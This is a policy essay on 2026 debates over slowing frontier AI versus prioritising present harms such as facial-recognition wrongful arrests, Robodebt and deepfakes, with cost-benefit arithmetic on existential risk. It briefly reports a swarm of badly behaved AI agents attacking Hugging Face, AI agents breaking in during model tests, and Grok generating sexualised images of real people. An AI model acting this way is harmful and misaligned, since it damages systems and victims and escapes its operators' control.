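O'Sullivan and Barkett both wrote about executives who wanted to go faster, but by the summer of 2026 some of those executives were behaving differently. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the lull that August to a yellow flag in a motor race, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, though the AI companies had no formal agreement to hold back. In September, Amodei adopted the phrase "pacing the frontier," which was already in use, for his three-step plan. It called for outside evaluators working inside each company, then coordination among democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian ones.

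He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of badly behaved agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He still thought the pause others had asked for in 2023 would have been pointless, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

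Altman agreed with him and promised to admit evaluators as well. Elon Musk also endorsed the plan, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. This is a much smaller concession, because a company that kept its best models for itself could still use them to build the next ones.

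At the end of November Anthropic went further and delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls this very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. When a model advances the frontier, the company will also wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than a hundred people to safety and security, in addition to dozens who had already moved, but that smaller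 research projects have continued during the delay.

Sceptics saw a sales pitch. Anthropic had sold shares to the public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had ever raised that way. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check the new one. In October, Anthropic had already told investors about the delay as a risk to its business, and it released new models ten days before the sale. Its shares rose about 7% on the day the essay came out, but index funds had to buy them that day anyway.

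The October filing is evidence for Anthropic as well as against it. Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did move the date, since a false statement to investors can be illegal. It is less clear whether moving it by six weeks hurt the company. Evaluators inside the company could settle part of this by confirming when training was due to start and when it did. Amodei says that some have begun work.

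Part of O'Sullivan's charge does not fit these events well. He wrote that the industry's warnings helped it keep regulation to a minimum, but in his second essay Amodei asks for binding laws on risk assessment, audits and the speed of development. He also asks Congress to let states be stricter and to leave companies liable for harm they carelessly cause. Barkett had argued that essays like Amodei's leave no room for AI to develop at another pace, but pace is now Amodei's main subject. Strict rules could still favour rich companies over small ones. Amodei also still calls a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. This is close to the reasoning Borretti attributes to executives.

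OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. New products still followed, and Mowshowitz noted in *AI #197* that the newest frontier model by early December was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

In a post that November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had questioned whether superintelligence was inevitable. Common Dreams reports that he asked the industry to stop treating it as a given that only had to be made safe. But he opened the same post by announcing that superintelligence "is arriving". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang never offered to slow Meta down or asked the government to force it to slow down. Fithian proposed that companies immediately stop training new frontier models and that the US negotiate with China.

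Politicians were divided too. Trump had refused a slowdown, but in September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Sanders called on the incoming Democratic majority in Congress to act.

Less drastic limits would cause shorter delays. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power, let auditors check the figures, and shift most of it from making AI more capable to serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on computing power for making AI more capable, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They don't think a year would be enough, and would use it to reach a more lasting agreement. Smith also thinks people could slow AI down, though not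 stop it, if they were frightened enough. He and the people he criticizes therefore disagree less about what is possible than about whether slowing AI is worthwhile.

Unlike voluntary delays, a law could penalize American companies for racing alone. If the penalty reduced the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2, each company would have a reason to hold back if it expected the others to obey. No authority can impose such a penalty on both the United States and China, so they would have to agree on one themselves and be able to catch each other cheating.

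## What is the case for putting present harms first?

The delays and limits that companies and politicians argued over in 2026 were for AI systems that did not exist yet. None of them would have helped Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman whom US Marshals arrested in July 2025 for bank fraud in North Dakota. A face-matching program had picked out her photograph, though she says she had never been to that state. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that she spent almost six months in custody, partly also because of an unrelated probation violation. People who put present harms first think lawmakers' time and research money should go to cases like hers before future systems.

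Many of the people who put present harms first study the AI that companies already sell. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and three of her co-authors on an earlier paper about the dangers of language models answered the open letter of March 2023 within days. In their statement for DAIR (2023), they complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way. Alex Hanna, also of DAIR, and the linguist Emily Bender then made the case to a wider public in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American. In 2025 Müller and Spielkamp gave a more philosophical version in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions.

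### Three harms on record

A face-matching program compares a suspect's picture with a database and returns the faces that look most alike. The culprit may not be in the database at all, and the more faces it contains, the more lookalikes the program will find:

innocent matches per search = innocent faces in the database × chance that any one of them matches wrongly

A search of ten million faces, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, would turn up about ten innocent people. An officer or witness who then compares the photographs will see a likeness, because the program selected people who look like the suspect.

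In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, Yu and Wessler name 14 people whom American police wrongly arrested after such a match, the first in 2019. Both authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents some of the victims. One of them, Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail after Maryland police got warrants for her arrest over bank fraud there. Detectives thought she looked like the woman on the bank's camera and didn't check where she had been.

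Police had made 15 known wrongful arrests involving facial recognition matches by June 2026, according to ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest*. By September the count was at least 16, according to Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, cited in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. The true number is probably higher, because police don't always disclose that they used a match. In Williams's case, they concealed it from the court that issued the warrant.

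Sexual deepfakes are far more common. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a random sample of images from xAI's chatbot Grok to estimate that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The estimate includes pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, and the group did not establish which images showed real people who had not consented, so the number of victims is unknown. Publishing intimate images of real people without their consent, including AI-made ones, has been a federal crime in the United States since May 2025. Since May 2026 platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

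The third harm came from the Australian welfare scheme known as Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019. A computer took a person's yearly income from tax records and divided it by 26, and the scheme treated the result as what she had earned every fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her income for the year was A$26,000, so the scheme treated her as if she had earned A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming benefits and had lied about it. She then had to prove otherwise or pay.

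In 2021 a federal judge, Bernard Murphy, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. The government refunded the money and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, after an official inquiry had shown how much civil servants knew, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. If the victims shared the combined A$587 million equally, each would get less than A$1,400.

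All of these harms could continue if AI progress stopped today. Police already have face-matching programs, and many people have downloaded image generators that no company can take back. Australia has abandoned Robodebt, but any government could repeat it because it required no math beyond division. Robodebt arguably isn't AI, but it belongs here because critics of present systems object to handing decisions even to simple machines.

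A halt might preserve some faults that newer software would reduce. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* notes that most face-matching algorithms have shown bias in US government tests, but that the best ones now show only very small differences between groups. But a halt would probably stop deepfakes from getting more convincing. It would also make break-ins like those by AI agents in 2026 rarer, since they came from tests of new models.

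### Certainty

Nobody has to forecast these harms. Lipps went to jail, and the Australian government sent out the debt notices. People working to prevent more such cases know that the problem exists, whereas a loss of control over advanced AI might never happen even if nobody worked to prevent it.

Müller and Spielkamp add that estimates of existential risk give a false impression of precision, because they are only experts' opinions. Some longtermists then multiply even a 1% chance by the almost endless number of people who might live in the future. The result outweighs any harm limited to people alive today, including violations of their human rights.

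But people can't avoid acting on opinions about unprecedented events. A government that spends nothing on a danger because nobody can measure its probability is acting as if the probability were close to zero, which is also an opinion. Critics have a stronger case against multiplying the risk by the number of people in future generations, but not everyone who fears advanced AI relies on that calculation.

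We can also be certain that a harm exists without knowing how large it is. Robodebt and wrongful arrests are equally certain, but Robodebt affected 433,000 people, while the wrongful arrests have 16 known victims, who each suffered much more. Hanna and Bender's article in Scientific American lists many harms, from wage theft to discrimination in health care, but gives no figure for any of them, so readers who accept the whole list still can't tell from it which harm should come first.

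Müller and Spielkamp also suggest that present harms could lead to catastrophe. Human rights violations could weaken democracy, which could make it harder for countries to cooperate, and without cooperation they may be unable to deal with existential threats. They consider this about as plausible as a catastrophe from misaligned AI and suspect that longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model. They may be right. But each step is a forecast, so this argument lacks the certainty that otherwise favors putting present harms first.

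### Victims with names

Someone who wrongs a person owes her something he doesn't owe strangers. If a city jails the wrong woman, it can't refuse to compensate her on the grounds that the money would save more people if spent on vaccines. Müller and Spielkamp argue more generally that benefits elsewhere can't simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. On this view, it is a mistake to compare a few wrongful arrests with billions of possible deaths, because the people arrested have a claim that doesn't depend on how many of them there are.

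People who have already been harmed can be owed a great deal. Yu and Wessler write that Williams lost her job because of the arrest. When the last charges collapsed, the jail released her in mid-December without a phone or money, halfway across the country from home. Five years later, she is still trying to recover. Lipps says that she lost her home, car and belongings while in custody, and is asking for $10 million.

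Even an identifiable victim may get no redress. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, and held her for ten hours. A judge called her arrest troubling "for many reasons" but dismissed her case against the officer, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025).

Alain Vizcay Osorio has done better so far. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested him for cheque fraud in 2024, and he later showed he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his case go ahead, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge also found that the detective could not, at this stage, rely on the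 immunity that often protects American officials from such lawsuits.

This argument helps establish what Fargo, the city whose police sought Lipps's arrest, may owe her. It is less useful to a charitable foundation or a young researcher who never wronged Lipps and has to decide whom to help. People can also be wronged before anyone can identify them. A company that buries leaking barrels of poison in a field wrongs the family who build a house there forty years later, even though nobody can say in advance who they will be. By the same reasoning, a company that took a reckless risk with advanced AI would wrong the people it endangered, even if no disaster followed.

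### Remedies that people can test

Police, courts and legislatures can try a remedy for a present harm, see whether it works and change it if it doesn't. Under a settlement with one of the wrongly arrested men, Detroit police may no longer ask for an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition match and a photo line-up. Indiana has passed a similar rule, and more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have banned police from using facial recognition.

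Lipps's case shows how much procedure matters. According to her lawsuit, police in neighbouring West Fargo looked at the same match and decided not to seek charges because nothing else supported it. Fargo's police sought charges anyway. They have since admitted errors and stopped using matches from West Fargo's system.

A written policy may not be enough. According to Osorio's complaint, Florence already told its officers to treat matches only as leads. Yu and Wessler say police departments elsewhere have ignored similar warnings. A rule that requires a court to refuse the warrant might work better, because it doesn't depend on an officer's restraint.

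Testing remedies is also harder than it sounds when the known cases are so few. Detroit made three of the known wrongful arrests between July 2019 and February 2023, about three in four years. Yu and Wessler's list, published in 2026, includes no later case from the city. If such arrests had continued at the same average rate, Detroit would have had about 2.25 more in the next three years, and the chance of none by luck would have been:

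chance of no cases = e^(−expected cases) = e^(−2.25) ≈ 10%

That is encouraging but far from proof, especially as some cases may not have come to light. OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026), an AI-written summary, also reports that Detroit's facial recognition searches have fallen 91% since 2023. If fewer searches explain the improvement, some crimes may have gone unsolved as a result, but the summary doesn't include a figure for those.

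Even so, Detroit can get more evidence each year and change its rules again, which nobody can do with rules for systems that don't exist yet.

### A burden on people with little power

Present harms tend to fall on people who can do little about them. Robodebt sent its demands to people who were or had been on benefits, many of whom could not afford a lawyer. Most of the Americans known to have been wrongfully arrested after a face match are Black, and Yu and Wessler cite studies showing that false matches are more common for people of colour, women, the young and the old. Gebru and her co-authors also point to migrants at automated borders, gig workers, artists whose work companies took without paying, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems.

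The critics conclude that these harms deserve extra weight, because losing A$2,000 does far more damage to someone on benefits than to an executive. DAIR also wants the people most affected to have a say in decisions about AI, and objects to leaving those decisions to technology leaders or to academics who depend on the industry's money. The signatories of the 2023 letter included professors and one of the richest men in the world. Margaret Mitchell, another critic of the letter, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

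Giving extra weight to the worst off won't always put present harms first. If AI took over most jobs and workers lost their bargaining power, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, people without savings could suffer first. People not yet born have no say in today's decisions, so concern for the powerless could also be a reason to focus on future harms. The argument about who decides is harder to answer. Someone can think that existential risk is the most important problem in the world and still agree that a few executives and researchers shouldn't decide on their own what to do about it.

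### Firms that can answer for it now

Courts and regulators can act today against the companies and agencies behind present harms. DAIR argues that talk of powerful digital minds obscures this by shifting responsibility from the builders to the machine. Its statement asks for laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products produce. Hanna and Bender similarly complained that the voluntary promises AI executives made when they met President Biden in 2023 hinted at future threats and had no force.

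Müller and Spielkamp explain why companies might prefer to discuss the distant future. If superintelligence stays under control, their profits are safe, and if it kills everyone, profits no longer matter. Worrying about it costs them nothing in the near term, while a rule about present harms could cost them money this year. Musk fits this suspicion well. He signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, and less than three years later his company's chatbot, Grok, was editing photographs to undress the people in them. After a public outcry, X, his social network, said it had blocked Grok from doing this to images of real people.

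The explanation that companies talk about future risks because it is easy fits the end of 2026 less well, since Anthropic has delayed training its next model and asked for binding laws on the pace of development. Such talk is easy only as long as nobody makes companies act on it.

Holding builders responsible is also harder than the critics suggest. Lipps is suing a city and a detective. Clearview AI, whose program reportedly made the match, says its results are only meant as leads, which allows it to blame the police. To make the company pay, someone would have to show that the program was defective or that the company knew how police would use it. It was much clearer whom to blame with Grok, because one owner controlled both the image generator and the network where people shared the pictures.

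### Does talk of extinction distract from all this?

Many critics also think that worrying about future AI does damage, a claim that none of the arguments so far depends on. In May 2026 Bender told the BBC that companies' warnings about their products fitted a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". The complaint, as summarised in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), is that such warnings distract from the harm the companies are already doing.

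In Scientific American, Hanna and Bender had gone further and called the idea of AI destroying humanity a fantasy, arguing in part that language models can't reason. That claim looks weaker after agents planned and coordinated the attack on Hugging Face, but the harms they list would be just as real even if it were wrong.

Swoboda and colleagues have made the most careful attempt to set out the distraction argument as premises. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects, and the second is that anything with these effects distracts people from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it and whether it would distract anyone.

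| Alleged effect | Does it occur? | Does the talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Investment has soared | No evidence that it does | Not shown |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and ask to regulate themselves | They are prominent, but not alone | Their existing wealth and power are a likelier cause | It could |
| Companies steer public debate towards future risks | Little evidence | Little evidence | Somewhat, if they played down present harms |
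| Politicians concentrate on laws about future AI | Mostly not | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

They note that investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, since it could have attracted both the money and the fear. On executives, they point out that tobacco and energy companies also dominated debates about their products, but by playing down the risks. Many people who warn of existential risk want regulation now, which is unlikely to help companies avoid it.

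Their evidence on companies is thinner. They mention that Google's chief executive called biased pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. This shows that a company will react to an embarrassing fault, but it doesn't show what its lobbyists tell legislators. They also cite whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks, and they take this as a sign that OpenAI wanted less discussion of every kind of harm.

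Their evidence about politicians comes mostly from California, whose governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. In September 2025, however, Newsom signed a law that makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and two weeks later he signed another on companion chatbots. California now has laws on both kinds of risk, which doesn't suggest that one displaced the other.

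Swoboda and colleagues don't think distraction would necessarily follow even if all four effects occurred, because attention to one danger of a technology can draw attention to its others. They accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend time removing prejudice from training data, which one worried about extinction might consider useless. Overall, Swoboda and colleagues find the argument "largely unsupported". One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter, so the paper isn't independent of the dispute. Still, it shows that critics have mostly asserted the causal link without testing it.

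### What three experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first experiment included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favorable result afterwards.

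Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, a second read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. To keep the style the same, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like the New York Times.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. "Capability" meant whether AI would cause or be able to cause an outcome, "likelihood" meant whether the outcome would happen within ten years, and "impact" meant how significant it would be if it did. The first experiment measured only capability. Hoes and Gilardi realised this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so they measured those separately in the second experiment and measured all three in the third.

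If headlines about extinction distracted people from immediate harms, those who read them should have rated these harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the differences between the two groups, with adjusted P-values in brackets. These measure how easily chance could produce such a result, corrected for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had 69 hypotheses, so without the correction, three or four would be expected to pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

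| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks, 1–5 scale | +0.28 (under 0.01) | not asked | +0.25 (0.01) |
| Capability to cause immediate harms, 1–5 scale | +0.18 (under 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms, 1–10 scale | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harms, 1–10 scale | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

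The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently make people less worried about immediate harms, and in the first study they also made people think AI was more capable of causing those harms.

The exception is the impact of immediate harms in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points on the ten-point scale. The adjusted P-value of 0.051 is too close to the usual threshold to dismiss the fall. But in the larger Study 3, the rating rose slightly. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points, which would be very small even if it were real.

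In Study 3, people in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. They gave the two kinds of risk similar scores for impact, which is surprising if existential harm means the end of humanity. They may not have taken extinction literally, or a scale that stops at ten may leave too little room above a serious harm like mass job losses.

These results are good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which frightening stories about the future make readers care less about the present. Participants read five headlines once, so the experiments can't show what years of such stories would do. Arvind Narayanan, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the paper and said publicly that he had been wrong about distraction. He also distinguished two versions of the worry, one about individual opinions and one about the groups that try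 to influence policy. He no longer believed the second version either, but the experiments tested only the first.

### Where the attention and money went

Swoboda and colleagues rely for evidence about institutions on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who examined what happened to work on present harms after existential risk became news that spring. Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more speculative dangers. Prominent critics of present systems gained followers on Twitter at least as fast as before.

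Google searches showed a similar pattern. Grunewald used a statistical model to separate interest in existential risk from interest in AI generally. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of how much a figure varies), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, tended to rise by 0.3 standard deviations, and searches about copyright tended to fall by 0.3. Grunewald found no clear effect for most other topics. The model may have left out other causes of people's interest, so these figures are weak evidence.

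Funding rose too. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, almost four times as much per year. Ford's grants to DAIR went from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. But foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so some of this money may reflect choices they made before the public began to worry about extinction.

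At the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023, however, three of the four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. An international meeting may well be the right place to address dangers that cross borders. Countries hold summits on climate change, for example, but deal with litter themselves.

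Grunewald, who works in AI governance, discloses that he is closer to the people who worry about existential risk. His figures end in 2023, and growth doesn't rule out distraction, because everything to do with AI grew after ChatGPT. If funding for work on present harms doubled but would have tripled without the talk of extinction, the figures would still show growth. Müller and Spielkamp point to $336 million that one foundation, Open Philanthropy, has spent on AI safety research. To show that this money came at the expense of work on present harms, they would need to show that the foundation would otherwise have spent it on that work.

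Survey answers can't fill that gap. A participant can rate two dangers as equally serious, but an editor has one front page and a legislative committee has time for only so many hearings. If a committee gave its only AI hearing of the year to extinction, people like Lipps could lose their chance to testify, even if voters were still as worried about wrongful arrests. Neither the experiments nor Grunewald's figures would include the hearing the committee didn't hold, the grant a foundation didn't make or the article an editor turned down.

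## What is the case for putting the risks of future systems first?

A legislative committee with time for only one hearing on AI might have to choose between wrongful arrests caused by today's AI and the chance that people will lose control of advanced AI. Those who would choose loss of control usually give three reasons: it could hurt far more people than any present harm does (scale), nobody could put it right (irreversibility), and few people are working to prevent it (neglect).

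The argument from scale doesn't depend on any unusual moral view. About eight billion people are alive today, and an event that killed them all would be the worst in history even if nobody would have been born after them. Longtermists consider the loss much greater because they also count the people who would have lived later.

Irreversibility matters whether or not one accepts longtermism. Present harms can be irreversible too. Angela Lipps cannot get back the six months she spent in jail after a wrongful arrest, but police and courts can still change the rules for the next suspect. If people permanently lost control over AI, they could no longer correct that mistake or any other. Longtermists add that every later generation would have to live with the loss, or would never exist.

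The claim that work on preventing a global catastrophe from AI is neglected depends on how much money and staff the work has, so it can go out of date. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley put spending on it at less than $100 million a year. A small budget is a reason to spend more, because the best projects usually get funded first. If each doubling of a $100 million budget lowered the risk by the same amount, the first doubling would cost $100 million and the fifth would cost $1.6 billion. The work is less neglected than it was. Thorstad mentions that the Future of Life Institute alone received more than $600 million for such work, and Anthropic has moved over a hundred people to safety and security.

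### Counting everyone who might ever live

The longtermist version of the argument starts from Derek Parfit's comparison of two wars, one that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone. The first would leave about 80 million people, who could rebuild over the following centuries. Parfit thought the second would be many times worse, because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed.

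In 2013 Nick Bostrom put numbers on this. He imagined a billion people living on Earth at any time for another billion years, which comes to 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. He then asked what it would be worth to lower the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸:

lives saved on average = 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 100 million

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) quotes this calculation and a similar one by Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, who estimated that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids cost about 14 cents for each life saved, counting future lives. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that saving a life today by giving out bed nets against malaria costs about $5,000.

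Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. He estimated a 10% chance of one from AI alone over a century, based on a 50% chance that human-level AI would arrive and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it did.

This version needs three moral and factual claims. The number of future people has to be enormous, their lives have to be good on average, and it has to be better for more good lives to exist. Many people reject the last claim, believing that we should make people happy but have no duty to bring more happy people into existence. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which only 23% of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose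 that future life would be much better than today's.

Someone who gives no weight to unborn people can also think extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths, because it would end every language and family and leave unfinished everything that earlier generations hoped their descendants would complete.

Shulman and Thornley sympathize with longtermism but don't think a democracy can base its policy on it. If the loss of future generations outweighs nearly everything else, governments should cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for even minuscule reductions in the risk of that loss, and voters would vote out any government that tried.

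They also think the extra spending would achieve little, because each precaution reduces the benefit of the others. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ infects more than a thousand people, and a 10% chance that it then destroys humanity's future. The overall risk is 1%. Safer laboratories that halved the first chance would reduce the overall risk by half a percentage point. If early detection had already halved the second chance, the same laboratories would reduce it by only a quarter of a point. Once a government had paid for the precautions its own citizens would want, further precautions would therefore reduce the risk by less and less.

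### Counting only people now alive

In 2022 Matthew Yglesias argued in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* that worry about AI doesn't depend on longtermist philosophy. Suppose someone studying bed nets discovered a new malaria parasite that was likely to wipe out humanity within the lifetime of people now alive. She would have to convince others that the parasite was real, but not that extinction was worth preventing. He thought the same was true of AI. The people he had read expected a danger within 20 to 40 years, and he thought the controversy was about whether they were right on the facts.

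Governments have a method for deciding how much to spend on preventing deaths. They observe how much people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk, for example by buying smoke alarms or turning down dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

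Now suppose a programme would lower the chance of everyone's death by 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand. For 340 million Americans, at $13 million per life:

340 million × 0.001 × $13 million = $4.4 trillion

The programme would save 340,000 American lives on average and be worth $13,000 to each American. The calculation leaves out foreigners and anyone not yet born.

Shulman and Thornley's own calculation is more cautious. They consider catastrophes that kill at least five billion people, so each American has at least a five-in-nine chance of dying if one occurs. They use the lowest official value of a life, $7 million, and assume that the government pays the full cost upfront but gets the benefit only after ten years. Even discounted by 7% a year, the benefit is $646 billion, of which $517 billion comes from years of life that Americans already alive would gain. The measures they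 recommend would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. Under the assumptions they consider more realistic, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

### What the trillions depend on

Both calculations assume that the money lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, which nobody has measured. Shulman and Thornley defend the figure by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours. They think their programme would prevent a catastrophe within the decade in at least one in a thousand of those worlds. That may be right, but it is a judgement about what seems plausible.

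The $4.4 trillion figure shrinks quickly under less favorable assumptions. Suppose the 0.1-percentage-point reduction came from removing a tenth of a 1% risk. If the risk is really 0.01%, removing a tenth of it saves a hundredth as many lives.

| Assumption | Average reduction in the risk | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The spending works as hoped | 0.1 points | $4.4 trillion |
| It has only a one-in-ten chance of working | 0.01 points | $440 billion |
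| It works, but the risk is a hundred times smaller | 0.001 points | $44 billion |
| Both | 0.0001 points | $4.4 billion |

A $400 billion programme would be easily worth its cost in the first case, barely worth it in the second, and a waste of money in the other two. A $10 billion programme would be worth its cost in all but the last case.

The difference matters because Shulman and Thornley expect work on AI to account for at most about $10 billion of their total. More than nine tenths of the itemized costs are for pandemics. Their result is therefore good support for protecting people against several catastrophes together, but it doesn't show how much safer AI research would make them.

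A programme can be worth its cost without being the top priority. If $400 billion lowered the risk of everyone's death by 0.1 percentage points, it would save eight million of the world's eight billion people on average, at $50,000 each. That is much less than the United States is willing to spend per life on road safety, but ten times GiveWell's estimate for bed nets. Yglesias reports that Eli Lifland, who tested such arguments before he became known for his forecasts, concluded that existential risk is the top priority only if we count future people. The figures above support his conclusion for a programme of that size. But a $10 billion programme would save lives more cheaply than bed nets if it lowered the risk by more than 0.025 percentage points.

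Yglesias replied that ranking the two was a little artificial. He could give money to bed nets every month, but after writing a few columns about AI he had little more to offer. He had also never seen anyone claim to need another $75 million for a plan that would very probably prevent extinction.

### A model that recommends spending much more

The Stanford economist Charles Jones reached far larger sums in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He compares AI with Covid, which killed about 0.3% of the people it threatened and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of a year's output. He values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. By this estimate, people should pay at most about 12% of output a year for ten years to remove the whole risk.

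Jones then built a model in which spending removes only part of the risk. His main case starts with a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's national output would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending would be 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. If people cared about one future generation as large as the present one, the optimal share would rise to 29.5%.

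A simple check casts doubt on these figures. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years comes to about 1.6 years of output, or $134,000 per person. That would lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. So people would pay about four times what the added safety is worth to them. The model seems to measure the value of life in single years of income but the cost in ten-year periods, which would make spending look about ten times as attractive as it should.

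How Jones's results change with his assumptions is more useful than their size. Even in this generous model, the best amount to spend falls to zero if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is five times less effective. In about a third of 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount was zero. Jones let the risk vary evenly between 0% and 2%, so only one simulation in twenty had a risk below 0.1%, where many sceptics would put it. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones has said he can't give the exact right number.

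Jones differs from Shulman and Thornley mainly over how much spending would reduce risk. On Jones's assumptions, $400 billion would lower the risk from AI by about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect their wider programme to lower risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, roughly twenty times as much. They assume that governments have left many cheap and effective measures untried, whereas Jones's model includes no especially good projects to fund first. Evidence about particular projects would do more to settle this disagreement than better estimates of the value of a life.

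### Why a grave outcome lowers the bar

The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price makes an argument that needs less arithmetic. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we should take it seriously. If a precaution would prevent the loss completely, it is worth taking when:

probability of the disaster > cost of the precaution ÷ size of the loss

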